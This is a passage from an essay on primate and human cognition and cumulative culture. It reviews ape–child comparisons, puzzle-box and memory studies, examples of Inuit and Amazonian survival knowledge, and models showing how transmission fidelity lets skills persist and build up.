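Guessing also distorts the scores. If a subject knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and guesses between two cups on the rest, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 61 per cent therefore means knowing the answer 22 per cent of the time, and a score of 85 per cent means knowing it 70 per cent of the time, so a lead of 24 points becomes one of 48. Lucky guesses were possible on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which helps explain why the apes look so much better at physical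 problems than at social ones.

The battery also barely separates apes from monkeys. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs did better than apes on the scale for understanding other minds. If the tasks do not distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equal. The difference between toddlers and chimpanzees in copying is harder to dismiss because it is so large.

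### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, studied learning in groups instead of one individual at a time. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys got carrot, then apple, then grapes. Children got larger and more attractive stickers at each stage.

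The children, aged three and four, had two and a half hours with the box, and 15 of 35 reached the last stage. Four groups of chimpanzees had 30 hours each, and 1 of the 33 chimpanzees reached it. None of the capuchins reached it in 53 hours. In each of four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box and then returned her to the group, but her example did not help the others much.

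Three behaviours were associated with success among the children: they told one another what to do ("push that button there"), copied what they had just watched someone do, and gave away stickers they had won. The researchers counted 23 cases of teaching and 215 gifts among the children, and saw neither behaviour in the animals. Of the 15 children who reached the last stage, 9 had received teaching, 11 had received gifts, and 11 had copied more often than not. All 15 had at least one of these forms of support, whereas 7 of the 8 children who never got past the first stage had none. Dean and colleagues also found little evidence that the animals were held back because they stole rewards, because dominant animals bullied others, because they ignored solutions found by low-ranking animals, or because they were content with the first solution.

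They conclude that the children succeeded because of teaching, imitation and generosity. One argument for this is that cleverness might help a child copy better, but it would not explain why other children teach that child or give it stickers. This is reasonable, but the children worked in groups, and nobody can teach the last stage or give away its sticker until someone in the group has solved it. A group with one good solver would therefore show more teaching, more gifts and more success, even if the teaching contributed little.

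In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020), Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues ran the missing test by giving the box to children without any social support, and found that they could still reach the last stage. Teaching may well have made success more common, but it was not necessary. This is evidence that the difference the box measures is at least partly individual, since a small child can solve alone a three-stage problem that nearly every chimpanzee failed. Differences in interest in the task could explain some of that gap. The chimpanzees gave each other no gifts around this box, but chimpanzees can imitate and behave generously, according to the primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*.

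### Does a chimpanzee have a better memory than a student?

Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, reported that a chimpanzee beat people at a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest version of the test, five numerals appeared for 210 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to search the screen, and then turned into white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the vanished numerals, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 attempts. A young male called Ayumu succeeded on about 79 per cent of trials, and none of nine university students scored close to that.

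Ayumu had ten sessions of the test and had practised related tasks since he was four, while each student had one session of 50 trials. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on 15,000 trials over about fifteen weeks, with the numerals on screen for 650 milliseconds. The students then got 93 and 97 per cent right when the numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, according to *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013).

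Four trained people are too few to show that humans in general have better memories of this kind, and these four had used numerals since childhood. But the evidence that chimpanzees are superior is even weaker, since Ayumu's mother Ai scored below the human average in the comparison with the students. It is fair to conclude that the best chimpanzee and a practised person are in the same range.

Estimates of how *much* a chimpanzee can hold in mind vary more. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) puts it at one to three items, compared with the traditional estimate of five to nine for an adult human, and likens chimpanzees to children of four or five. Christoph Völter and colleagues reached a higher estimate in 2019 by letting chimpanzees search for food in a set of containers, which required remembering the ones they had already tried. Some remembered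 at least their last four choices. In Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Völter compares their performance to that of seven-year-olds.

The size of the human lead also depends on which estimate of human working memory one uses. Read and colleagues cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who argues that people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven by using memory strategies such as grouping. Völter's chimpanzees did not use search strategies to make the task easier, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*. Some of the difference may therefore come from strategies that people can learn from others, rather than from a larger memory.

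### Apes that grew up with people

A human upbringing does not seem to be enough to make an ape develop as a child does. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began to raise a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son Donald, and for nine months they treated the two alike. Gua kept up with Donald on many practical tests and was ahead on some, but she never spoke. Donald began to imitate her food calls. Keith and Catherine Hayes later spent years teaching the chimpanzee Viki to talk, and she learned about four rough words, including "mama" and "cup".

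Apes' vocal tracts are poorly suited to speech, as is their control over them, so later researchers used gestures and symbols. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught the chimpanzee Washoe more than 130 signs from American Sign Language. Herbert Terrace hoped to go further with a chimpanzee called Nim, but changed his mind after analysing thousands of Nim's sign combinations. Their average length stayed below two signs even as his vocabulary grew, whereas children's sentences quickly get longer. Nim's longest combinations mostly repeated a few signs asking for food, and video showed that he often copied what his teacher had just signed.

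The strongest results came from Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up his first symbols as an infant while Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying, without much success, to teach them to his adoptive mother, Matata. In a test of 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have learned the answer by routine, Kanzi carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. However, when a request named two objects joined by "and", he often fetched only one. His own messages remained short and were mostly requests.

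These apes did learn to point to inform people, which apes in cages usually do not. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that nearly every ape that people raised at home or taught symbols has pointed this way. Gua, for example, pointed to her nose when someone asked where it was. They were replying to Michael Tomasello and others, who had claimed that apes point only to get what they want, while children also point to inform people or to share interest. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye (2025) hid food under one of several cups while three bonobos, including Kanzi, looked on. The bonobos pointed to the cup more often, and sooner, when their human partner had not seen where the food went.

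Upbringing changes how an ape communicates and can raise its understanding of simple speech to a toddler's level. It has not produced an ape that tells a story, asks a stream of questions or keeps building longer sentences as children do. A child raised in the same house does these things without special training, so the difference in language is real and appears mostly after the first two or three years.

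### Were the comparisons fair?

Leavens and colleagues examined nine well-known studies that compared apes with children, including the one by Herrmann's team, and found that none had treated the two groups equally. The children came from families and the apes from institutions. The researchers tested the apes in cages, used somewhat different procedures for the two groups, and compared individuals of different ages. Herrmann's apes were between 3 and 21 years old. If a child finds food by following a pointing finger and an ape does not, the reason may be that the child has seen adults point every day and the ape has not, rather than an evolved difference between the species.

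Critics of comparisons between apes and children have their most persuasive evidence in cases where a small change removed the difference. One team put toys less than two metres from children and food six metres from apes. About half of the children pointed from where they were, while every ape walked closer first, and the team attributed this to a difference in social understanding. When Leavens and others put food at a distance like the children's, about half of 166 chimpanzees also signalled from where they were. In another study, the two apes that had grown up among people followed pointing about as well as the children did, but the published average hid this by combining them with the other apes.

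This criticism affects some results more than others. Caging by itself cannot explain why the chimpanzees in Herrmann's study matched children on physical tasks but trailed them on social ones, since the same animals faced the same experimenters through the same windows or mesh in both. A human upbringing, however, might help mainly on social tasks. A human demonstrator may also handicap an ape that has to copy a solution, but Dean's team used trained chimpanzees to demonstrate the puzzle box, and the onlookers still learned little. A large difference in social learning is therefore likely, though the scores of 86 and 10 per cent are not a reliable measure of it.

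The measured gap between apes and humans in understanding other minds has shrunk as experiments have improved. Tomasello, who co-wrote the 2007 study, writes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) that great apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others and use this to their advantage when they compete. Apes also seem closer to humans in physical reasoning. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) showed chimpanzees evidence that food was in one box and then stronger evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees changed their choice when the new evidence was stronger, and they took into account when earlier evidence turned out to be unreliable.

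### What adults add, and how much of it others taught them

The opposite objection is that comparing apes with toddlers understates the difference between apes and humans. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is nearly grown, while a child of two and a half still has most of its mental development ahead. Human adults discuss last year and next year, describe things that do not exist, follow arguments with many steps and calculate exactly with numbers they have never seen before. No ape has shown any of these abilities in a form close to the human one. The argument about small gains depends on how much of this an adult could do without being taught.

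An individual human can probably do much more with language than an individual ape can, provided there are other people to talk to. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils had no shared sign language and their teachers did not know one. The children invented one, and over the following years younger pupils made its grammar more regular and complex. No group of apes has done this, although Mélissa Berthet and colleagues (2025) found that wild bonobos combine calls in ways that change their meaning. Human children therefore seem to have an ability to build a language that apes lack, but the Nicaraguan children needed a community to use it.

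Mathematics depends much more on what people learn from others. The Mundurukú of the Amazon have no fixed words for numbers above about five. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that Mundurukú adults could compare and add large quantities approximately about as well as French adults, but had trouble with exact subtraction when the numbers were larger than those they had words for. Their brains are no different from those of people who do algebra. Herrmann and colleagues found that children and apes start with much the same sense of quantity, and suggest that instruction builds human mathematics on top of it.

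Teaching alone is not enough either. Ai was the first chimpanzee to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals, but she had to learn them one at a time, and each new numeral took her about as long as the one before. Children also learn "one", "two" and "three" slowly, but at around age four they realise that the next word in the list always means one more. After that they can use every number they can name. Ai never showed that she had made this inference, despite years of expert teaching.

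Individual humans and chimpanzees are therefore fairly close in tracking objects, judging rough quantities, remembering what they have just seen and using simple tools, but far apart in copying new techniques, building sentences and extending a rule without limit. No one has measured the abilities of an untaught adult, because no one may raise a child in isolation. But the largest known differences are in abilities that are of limited use to a person alone, since copying requires someone to copy and language requires someone to talk to. A lone human would probably still outperform a lone chimpanzee at many problems, as the child who solves the puzzle box unaided suggests, but these experiments give no reason to expect an individual lead nearly as large as the difference between the two species' effects on the world.

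## Does human power come from individual reasoning or from accumulated culture?

Most of the growth in human impact came long after people had brains like ours. The oldest fossils that researchers usually assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and their brains were already of modern size. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so 96 per cent of the species' history had passed before anyone grew crops. Perhaps five million people were alive then. If each of them ate about 3 billion joules of food a year and burned as much again in firewood, humanity used 0.03 quintillion joules a year (a quintillion is a billion billion). It now uses about 600 quintillion, 20,000 times as much, although brains have if anything shrunk slightly.

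Vinding bases his main objection on this timing. He argues that the leap in understanding and technology came between early humans and people today, and that early humans could presumably have learned modern science if someone had taught them. This is less certain for the earliest members of our species, who may have thought somewhat differently from us. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But even the later date is more than 20,000 years before farming. People also began to farm independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, and the ancestors of Native Americans had left Asia thousands of years earlier, so a late mutation for cleverness could not have reached all these groups. They probably had the ability already, and the end of the ice age made farming practical.

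Farming is a rather late starting point, though, because foragers with no crops or metal had already spread further than any other land mammal. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), people reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by 13,000. They probably drove many large animals extinct on the way. Chimpanzees never left the African tropics. Brain size can't explain the growth since farming began, because it stayed the same, but that leaves open what allowed foragers to spread so far.

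### When tools became too complex to invent alone

Stone tools show roughly when hominins began to depend on knowledge that no one could work out alone. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps in making each kind of tool. Their baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture came from the tools of other primates, the efforts of people who had never worked stone, and experiments that broke flakes off at random. The figures below are from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), except those for the oldest tools, which are from Scientific American.

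| | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

A method with eighteen steps is far more than three times as hard to discover as one with six. If a toolmaker has five options at each step and learns only at the end whether the tool works, there are about 16,000 possible six-step sequences and nearly 4 trillion eighteen-step ones. Nobody could find the longer method by trial and error in a lifetime, but a group that already had a good seventeen-step method might well discover one more step by chance.

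Paige and Perreault give 600,000 years ago as the latest likely date, since hominins may have accumulated knowledge about plants or wood much earlier without leaving a trace. Many archaeologists have argued for an earlier start because of handaxes, the almond-shaped stone tools that first appeared between 1.9 and 1.6 million years ago. They thought nobody could work out how to shape one without a model to copy. Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026), in *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*, tested this by having beginners direct an expert stoneworker. The beginners saw the target shape and chose which flake to remove next, while the expert, who had not seen it, only struck the blows. Three archaeologists independently agreed that beginners had produced handaxe shapes. This removes one reason for thinking that handaxes required copying. However, the beginners had modern brains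 and did not strike the stone themselves, so the experiment reveals little about how easily *Homo erectus* could have learned to do it.

### Starving in places where other people lived well

Boyd and colleagues do not believe that a person stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, could work out alone everything the Netsilik Inuit knew about living there. The Netsilik wore clothes made of caribou skins, which they took in autumn when the fur was the right thickness. They had no wood to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found one of its breathing holes under the snow, smelled it to check that it was still in use, probed its shape with a curved piece of antler, and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the hole moved. The Netsilik also lacked springy wood for bows,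 so they made short bows and lashed a web of sinew to the backs to stop them breaking.

European explorers unintentionally tested that claim. Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and went on to complete the Northwest Passage. Franklin's men were presumably about as intelligent as Amundsen's and the Netsilik, so Boyd and colleagues attribute the difference to local knowledge. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Netsilik lived in small groups and Amundsen had only six companions. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed more than a hundred sick sailors.

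*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes a case that avoids this problem. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills and their one remaining companion, John King, ran short of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then gathered and ground their own nardoo but left out parts of the local preparation, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the traditional preparation largely prevents this. Burke and Wills died, but King lived with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party found him.

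Local people can lose such knowledge too. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, the people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these things but could not make them. They went without for about forty years, and their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and taught them to make the tools again. The Polar Inuit knew the environment and had a strong incentive to reinvent the tools, so their case is better evidence than the stories of lost Europeans. Tasmanians also lost tools after the sea cut them off from Australia, though researchers dispute the reasons.

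### Practices that work without an explanation

These cases show that people need knowledge from others, but that knowledge could still have come from good reasoning in the past. Henrich's examples of food processing are meant to rule that out. Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A cook who relied on her own reasoning would probably drop the slow steps, and the remaining cyanide would take years to make anyone ill. Richerson and Boyd (2020) point out in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* that people have to maintain a practice like this despite their own intelligence, because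 the harmful amounts are too small to taste. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa in the seventeenth century without the full Amazonian method, and some people there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

In Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid several kinds of fish that can carry dangerous toxins. They keep the same taboos but give different reasons for them, so they evidently do not pass on an explanation with the rule. The taboos can therefore keep protecting people without an explanation. Someone may still have understood the danger when the taboos began, since an explanation can be lost while the rule survives.

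Boyd and colleagues explain how a technique could even improve without anyone understanding why it works, as long as people can recognise success. Suppose a hunter notices that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has its sinew tied differently, but only the sinew makes it shoot further. The hunter copies all three features and gets a better bow. Someone else then combines this bow's sinew with the shape of another good bow, and the result may be better than either.

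Accidents can also help. After guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that their kayaks drifted off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to his stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but it didn't work well. Younger men made cruder versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and there the plate worked. Reimer used reasoning to try to solve the problem, but the crucial improvement came by accident.

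Children seem well suited to learning by copying. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps, children tend to copy every step, while chimpanzees tend to skip the useless ones. The chimpanzees do better on the box, but a child who copies every step of preparing manioc keeps the one that removes the poison.

### The case for reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Animals evolve speed or armour to avoid being eaten, and plants evolve poisons, but these defences take many generations. Humans can invent a trap or find a way to remove a poison within a lifetime. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker argues that our ancestors had an enormous advantage because they could devise new attacks much faster than other species could evolve defences. The "cognitive niche" is this way of living by cause-and-effect reasoning and cooperation.

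Pinker's theory also includes language. Someone who teaches another person to fish gives them something valuable and still keeps the skill, so sharing knowledge is a good basis for cooperation between people who are not related. Cooperation in turn makes language more useful, since people have little reason to share information with enemies. Each ability increased the benefit of the others, so they evolved together. He suggests that hominins started down this path because they already had free hands, lived in groups and ate meat, which takes more intelligence to obtain than fruit.

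Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a kind of insect that gathers at its entrance. They fill the burrow with smoke by burning material from old termite nests, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. Then they listen at the ground and dig. On one occasion, after they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to mark where they should dig, and they found the armadillo on the first try. Pinker says that some of this knowledge came from earlier generations and that the hunters improvised some of it. They could not have improvised so well without understanding how burrows, smoke and sound behave, and blind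 copying doesn't explain that understanding.

Pinker calls it "superfluous" to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining how human mental abilities evolved, but he makes an exception for "what we call 'history'". That exception covers the rise of farming and science, so he can accept the whole timing argument. His dispute with Boyd and colleagues is mostly about what made history possible, and whether the people who used a technique generally understood it.

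Boyd and colleagues accept that people are cleverer than chimpanzees, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They argue that this can't be the main explanation, because cleverness varies a great deal among other animals without any comparable effect. Chimpanzees solve problems that monkeys can't, and monkeys are much cleverer than opossums, but none of these animals lives in nearly as many habitats as we do. They say the sharp difference between humans and other animals is in learning from others. This is a good argument against a smooth relationship between reasoning and success, but it is weaker against Pinker, who could reply that reasoning became far more useful once it combined with language.

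Pinker proposes a genetic test of his theory, but it would not distinguish his theory from the cultural one. He predicts that natural selection favoured many genes that affect intelligence, language or social behaviour, and he cites FOXP2, a gene whose mutations disrupt speech. Boyd and colleagues also expect selection to have favoured bigger brains and specialised abilities, because a large stock of cultural knowledge benefits people who can learn and use it.

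### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested more directly whether technology improves without understanding. They gave people a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to position the weights so that the wheel rolled down a sloping track as fast as possible. Placing the weights close to the axle helps because less energy goes into spinning the wheel, and a high centre of mass at the start helps it get moving.

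Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and saw the last two wheels the previous person had tried, along with their speeds. To test understanding, the researchers asked participants to predict how the wheels in each of ten pairs would compare. Five pairs varied how far the weights were from the axle, and five varied the centre of mass. The wheels got faster along the chains, but people at the end understood them no better than people at the beginning.

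In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. These theories had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities. A partly correct explanation can therefore be worse for further learning than a good example with no explanation.

François Osiurak and colleagues disagreed and repeated part of the experiment. They found that understanding did improve along with the wheel, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains. Osiurak calls the ability involved technical reasoning, meaning reasoning about how physical objects and tools work. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) describes a further study,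 which tested chains of people who could copy only part of a previous design or a degraded version of it. Understanding again increased over the generations, and participants' technical reasoning was its main predictor.

They suggest that reasoning helps people copy as well as invent. Someone who understands what a part is for can notice that it looks wrong and fix it, while someone who copies blindly passes on every mistake and adds a few more. Understanding therefore lets different people arrive at much the same good design even when they have seen only part of it. On this view, it makes little sense to treat faithful copying as a purely social skill and invention as purely intellectual.

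Both results could be right. Derex's experiment showed that technology can improve without growing understanding, but not that understanding rarely helps outside the laboratory. The task also made blind improvement unusually easy, because participants got an exact speed within seconds of every attempt, whereas a person processing manioc might wait years for any feedback. Nor did the experiment show that people could do without reasoning. The participants were modern adults who knew how to follow instructions, compare numbers and try sensible changes, and they started with some understanding, even if it did not grow. To find out how much of that ability the process needs, researchers would have to run similar chains with learners who have much less of it.

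### Chimpanzees, bumblebees and the limits of animal culture

If culture explains human power, it matters whether other animals have culture too. Many do in a loose sense, since they learn from one another where to go and what to eat. Researchers have usually held that only humans have culture in a stronger sense, learning from others things they could not have invented themselves. Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on that claim.

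Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to use the box, and over the next two months 14 others learned to do it. Training had much less effect in Dean and colleagues' study of a three-stage box, where trained females hardly helped their groups. A chimpanzee might have solved van Leeuwen's box without training if given more time, but social learning clearly made a large difference.

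Alice Bridges and colleagues found that bumblebees, whose brains have no more than about a million neurons, can also learn from another bee what they fail to work out alone. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red one to reach sugar water. The first push brought no reward, and none of the bees without a demonstrator solved the task in up to 24 days. Even the demonstrators learned only because the researchers temporarily rewarded them for the first step. Of 15 untrained bees that each spent time with a demonstrator, 5 learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

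An animal evidently doesn't need a large brain to learn something it would be unlikely to discover alone. But in both experiments, people had to supply the discovery. Chimpanzees and bees can pass on a new technique once one of them has it, but they seem to lack a steady source of new techniques worth keeping. Ferar and colleagues are more sceptical that apes copy skills from each other, pointing out that apes with no model to copy have reinvented most of the tool skills researchers see in the wild. Seeing what other apes do may mainly prompt an ape to work out a skill for itself.

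Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, and that accumulation by itself is not unique to us. A new leafcutter ant queen, for example, takes a piece of her mother's fungus when she founds a colony, so her colony inherits a crop that earlier generations of ants have farmed and changed. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in a pair of homing pigeons with a new one, and over successive replacements the pairs found more direct routes home than single birds did. But a route can't be improved any further once it is straight. Humans can use one invention as part of another, and can use a technique for a completely different purpose, so we don't run into a similar limit.

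If Morgan and Feldman are right, the important difference between humans and other animals may be that human culture kept accumulating, which is why it had such a large effect. Social learning is widespread among animals, and some species accumulate a modest amount of culture. The ability to combine techniques freely probably depends on individual abilities, such as planning a long sequence of steps and keeping track of subgoals, so it can't be attributed to culture or reasoning alone.

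### Can credit be divided between brains and culture?

Human power may not divide into a share from the brain and a share from culture. Suppose that impact equals individual ability multiplied by accumulated knowledge. In an invented example, a chimpanzee scores 1 on both, for an impact of 1, and a human scores 3 on ability and 1,000 on knowledge, for an impact of 3,000. Raising only the chimpanzee's ability to the human level would add 2 to its impact, and raising only its knowledge would add 999. The remaining 1,998 of the difference appears only when both change, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

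Crediting ability with a factor of 3 and knowledge with a factor of 1,000 overstates culture's contribution, because it assumes that a chimpanzee could use a thousand times as much knowledge if someone offered it. People raised Gua, Viki and Nim, but these apes took in very little human culture. Some of the factor of 1,000 is therefore an effect of the factor of 3. The lost explorers can't be used to correct for this overlap, because everyone in that comparison had a human brain. Their failures show only how badly humans do without the right culture.

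Theoretical work also suggests that social learning depends on individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a model in which animals can learn for themselves or use what others do as a guide. Copying isn't worthwhile if individuals know too little to be good guides, or if they can easily learn everything themselves. Animals come to rely on social learning only between these extremes. A species could therefore be fully able to copy and still not evolve to rely on it, because its members are too often wrong. The model is consistent with humans being clever and copying constantly, because it treats ability as relative to the difficulty of the environment, and people keep making their own environment more complicated.

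Even the strongest advocates of culture accept that individuals must contribute something. Richerson and Boyd describe the ape ancestor of humans as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for its tools. They argue that a whole population with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over many generations, produce things that no genius could invent alone. But individuals still need enough intelligence to come up with some improvements and recognise at least some of them as improvements, or there is nothing to accumulate.

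Culture in turn changes the brain. Henrich describes a start-up problem in which a large brain for learning from others isn't worth having unless others know a lot, but they won't know a lot until such brains exist. He speculates that life on the ground helped hominins get past this problem by freeing their hands and bringing them into larger groups, where they had more chances to watch one another. Once there was enough to learn, the best learners had more surviving children, and their descendants could add still more to what was known. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers' habit of moving between camps and cooperating with people outside the family created the conditions in which teaching and accurate copying evolved.

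The dates fit this kind of feedback reasonably well. By Gingerich's estimate, brains began to grow again about 700,000 years ago after a long pause, and stone tools became too complex for one person to invent by about 600,000 years ago. Neither date is precise enough to show which change came first, but the order matters less if the two changes reinforced each other.

The cultural explanation is therefore a serious objection only to the claim that a slightly cleverer individual is immediately far more powerful. A small improvement in individual ability could still have had vast effects by letting culture start to accumulate. But that improvement could have been in something narrower than intelligence, such as the motivation to copy others closely. In that case, human history would be weaker evidence about the effects of a general gain in problem-solving.

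Whatever the improvement was, it did not transform the world quickly. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and they also inherited cumulative culture if it began before their line separated from ours, as ASU News notes it may have. Yet they never became numerous, and our own population also stayed small for most of the past 300,000 years.

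## How can a slightly better ability to learn from others produce far more knowledge?

If a small improvement in learning started human culture, some process must turn a slight difference in how well people copy into a huge difference in how much they know. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such a process. In these models, ability mostly means transmission fidelity, the probability that one individual copies a skill correctly from another.

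The simplest case is a chain in which each person teaches a skill to one other. If each copy succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of people who ever hold the skill, including the first, is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *p*).

On average, the skill lasts about 10 steps if *p* is 0.90 and 20 steps if *p* is 0.95, so a rise of five percentage points doubles how long it lasts. The same rise from 0.50 to 0.55 only increases the average from 2 steps to 2.2. (The same formula gave the number of neutrons in a reactor below the critical point.) But the chain still always breaks eventually, and doubling how long a skill lasts is a much smaller change than the difference between human and chimpanzee culture.

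### Why one teacher is not enough

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) models how a skill is passed down in a whole population. If each learner copies one randomly chosen teacher with fidelity *p*, the share of people with the skill is multiplied by *p* every generation. At a fidelity of 0.9, a skill that everyone has at the start is down to 12 per cent of people after 20 generations and below 1 per cent after 44.

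Being useful does little to preserve a skill. A skill copied with a fidelity of 0.9 would persist only if it lengthened the time its owners survive as role models by more than 11 per cent. For 90 per cent of people to have it, the increase would have to be 111 per cent. Reinvention can keep the skill common only if the skill is easy to rediscover, because nearly half of those who failed to copy it would have to discover it alone.

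The result changes completely when learners have several teachers. Suppose a share *x* of the older generation has the skill and each learner tries to copy *n* of them, picked at random. The share in the next generation is then

1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*,

which is the chance that at least one attempt works. While the skill is rare, each person who has it passes it on to about *pn* others. It therefore spreads if *pn* is above 1 and dies out if *pn* is below 1, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. With two teachers per learner, the long-run results are:

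| Transmission fidelity *p* | Share of people with the skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 99% |

In a real population, a skill that starts with one person often disappears by chance before it can spread. At a fidelity of 0.6 with two teachers, this happens about two times in three. Enquist and colleagues simulated groups of 30 to 100 individuals and found that a small increase in fidelity could turn short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. The change was sharper in larger groups. They suggest that a small gain in fidelity could have made a large difference to human culture.

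However, this threshold is unlikely to be what separates humans from chimpanzees. An animal that watches ten others needs a fidelity of only 0.1 for a skill to persist, and chimpanzees already have dozens of local traditions. But they don't seem to improve those traditions steadily.

### From lasting skills to improving ones

People can improve a skill only while someone still has it, so a skill that lasts longer has more chances to be improved. In an invented example, each generation has a 2 per cent chance of improving a skill, and each improved version lasts as long as the original. If a version lasts 10 generations, the chance of an improvement before it disappears is 18 per cent, and the expected number of successive improvements is 0.2. If a version lasts 100 generations, the chance is 87 per cent and the expected number is 6.5. Making each version last ten times as long therefore produces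 about thirty times as many improvements.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated this kind of accumulation. Each group started with two of ten possible simple skills. At every step, the group invented another of the ten, combined two skills into a new one, modified an existing skill or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to disappear. After 5,000 steps, the researchers counted each group's skills and measured how complicated and useful they were.

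Culture accumulated only when the chance of a loss at each step was 0.5 or less, and much more accumulated at 0.4 than at 0.5. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combining skills explained 30 per cent, and the rate of inventing entirely new ones had no significant effect.

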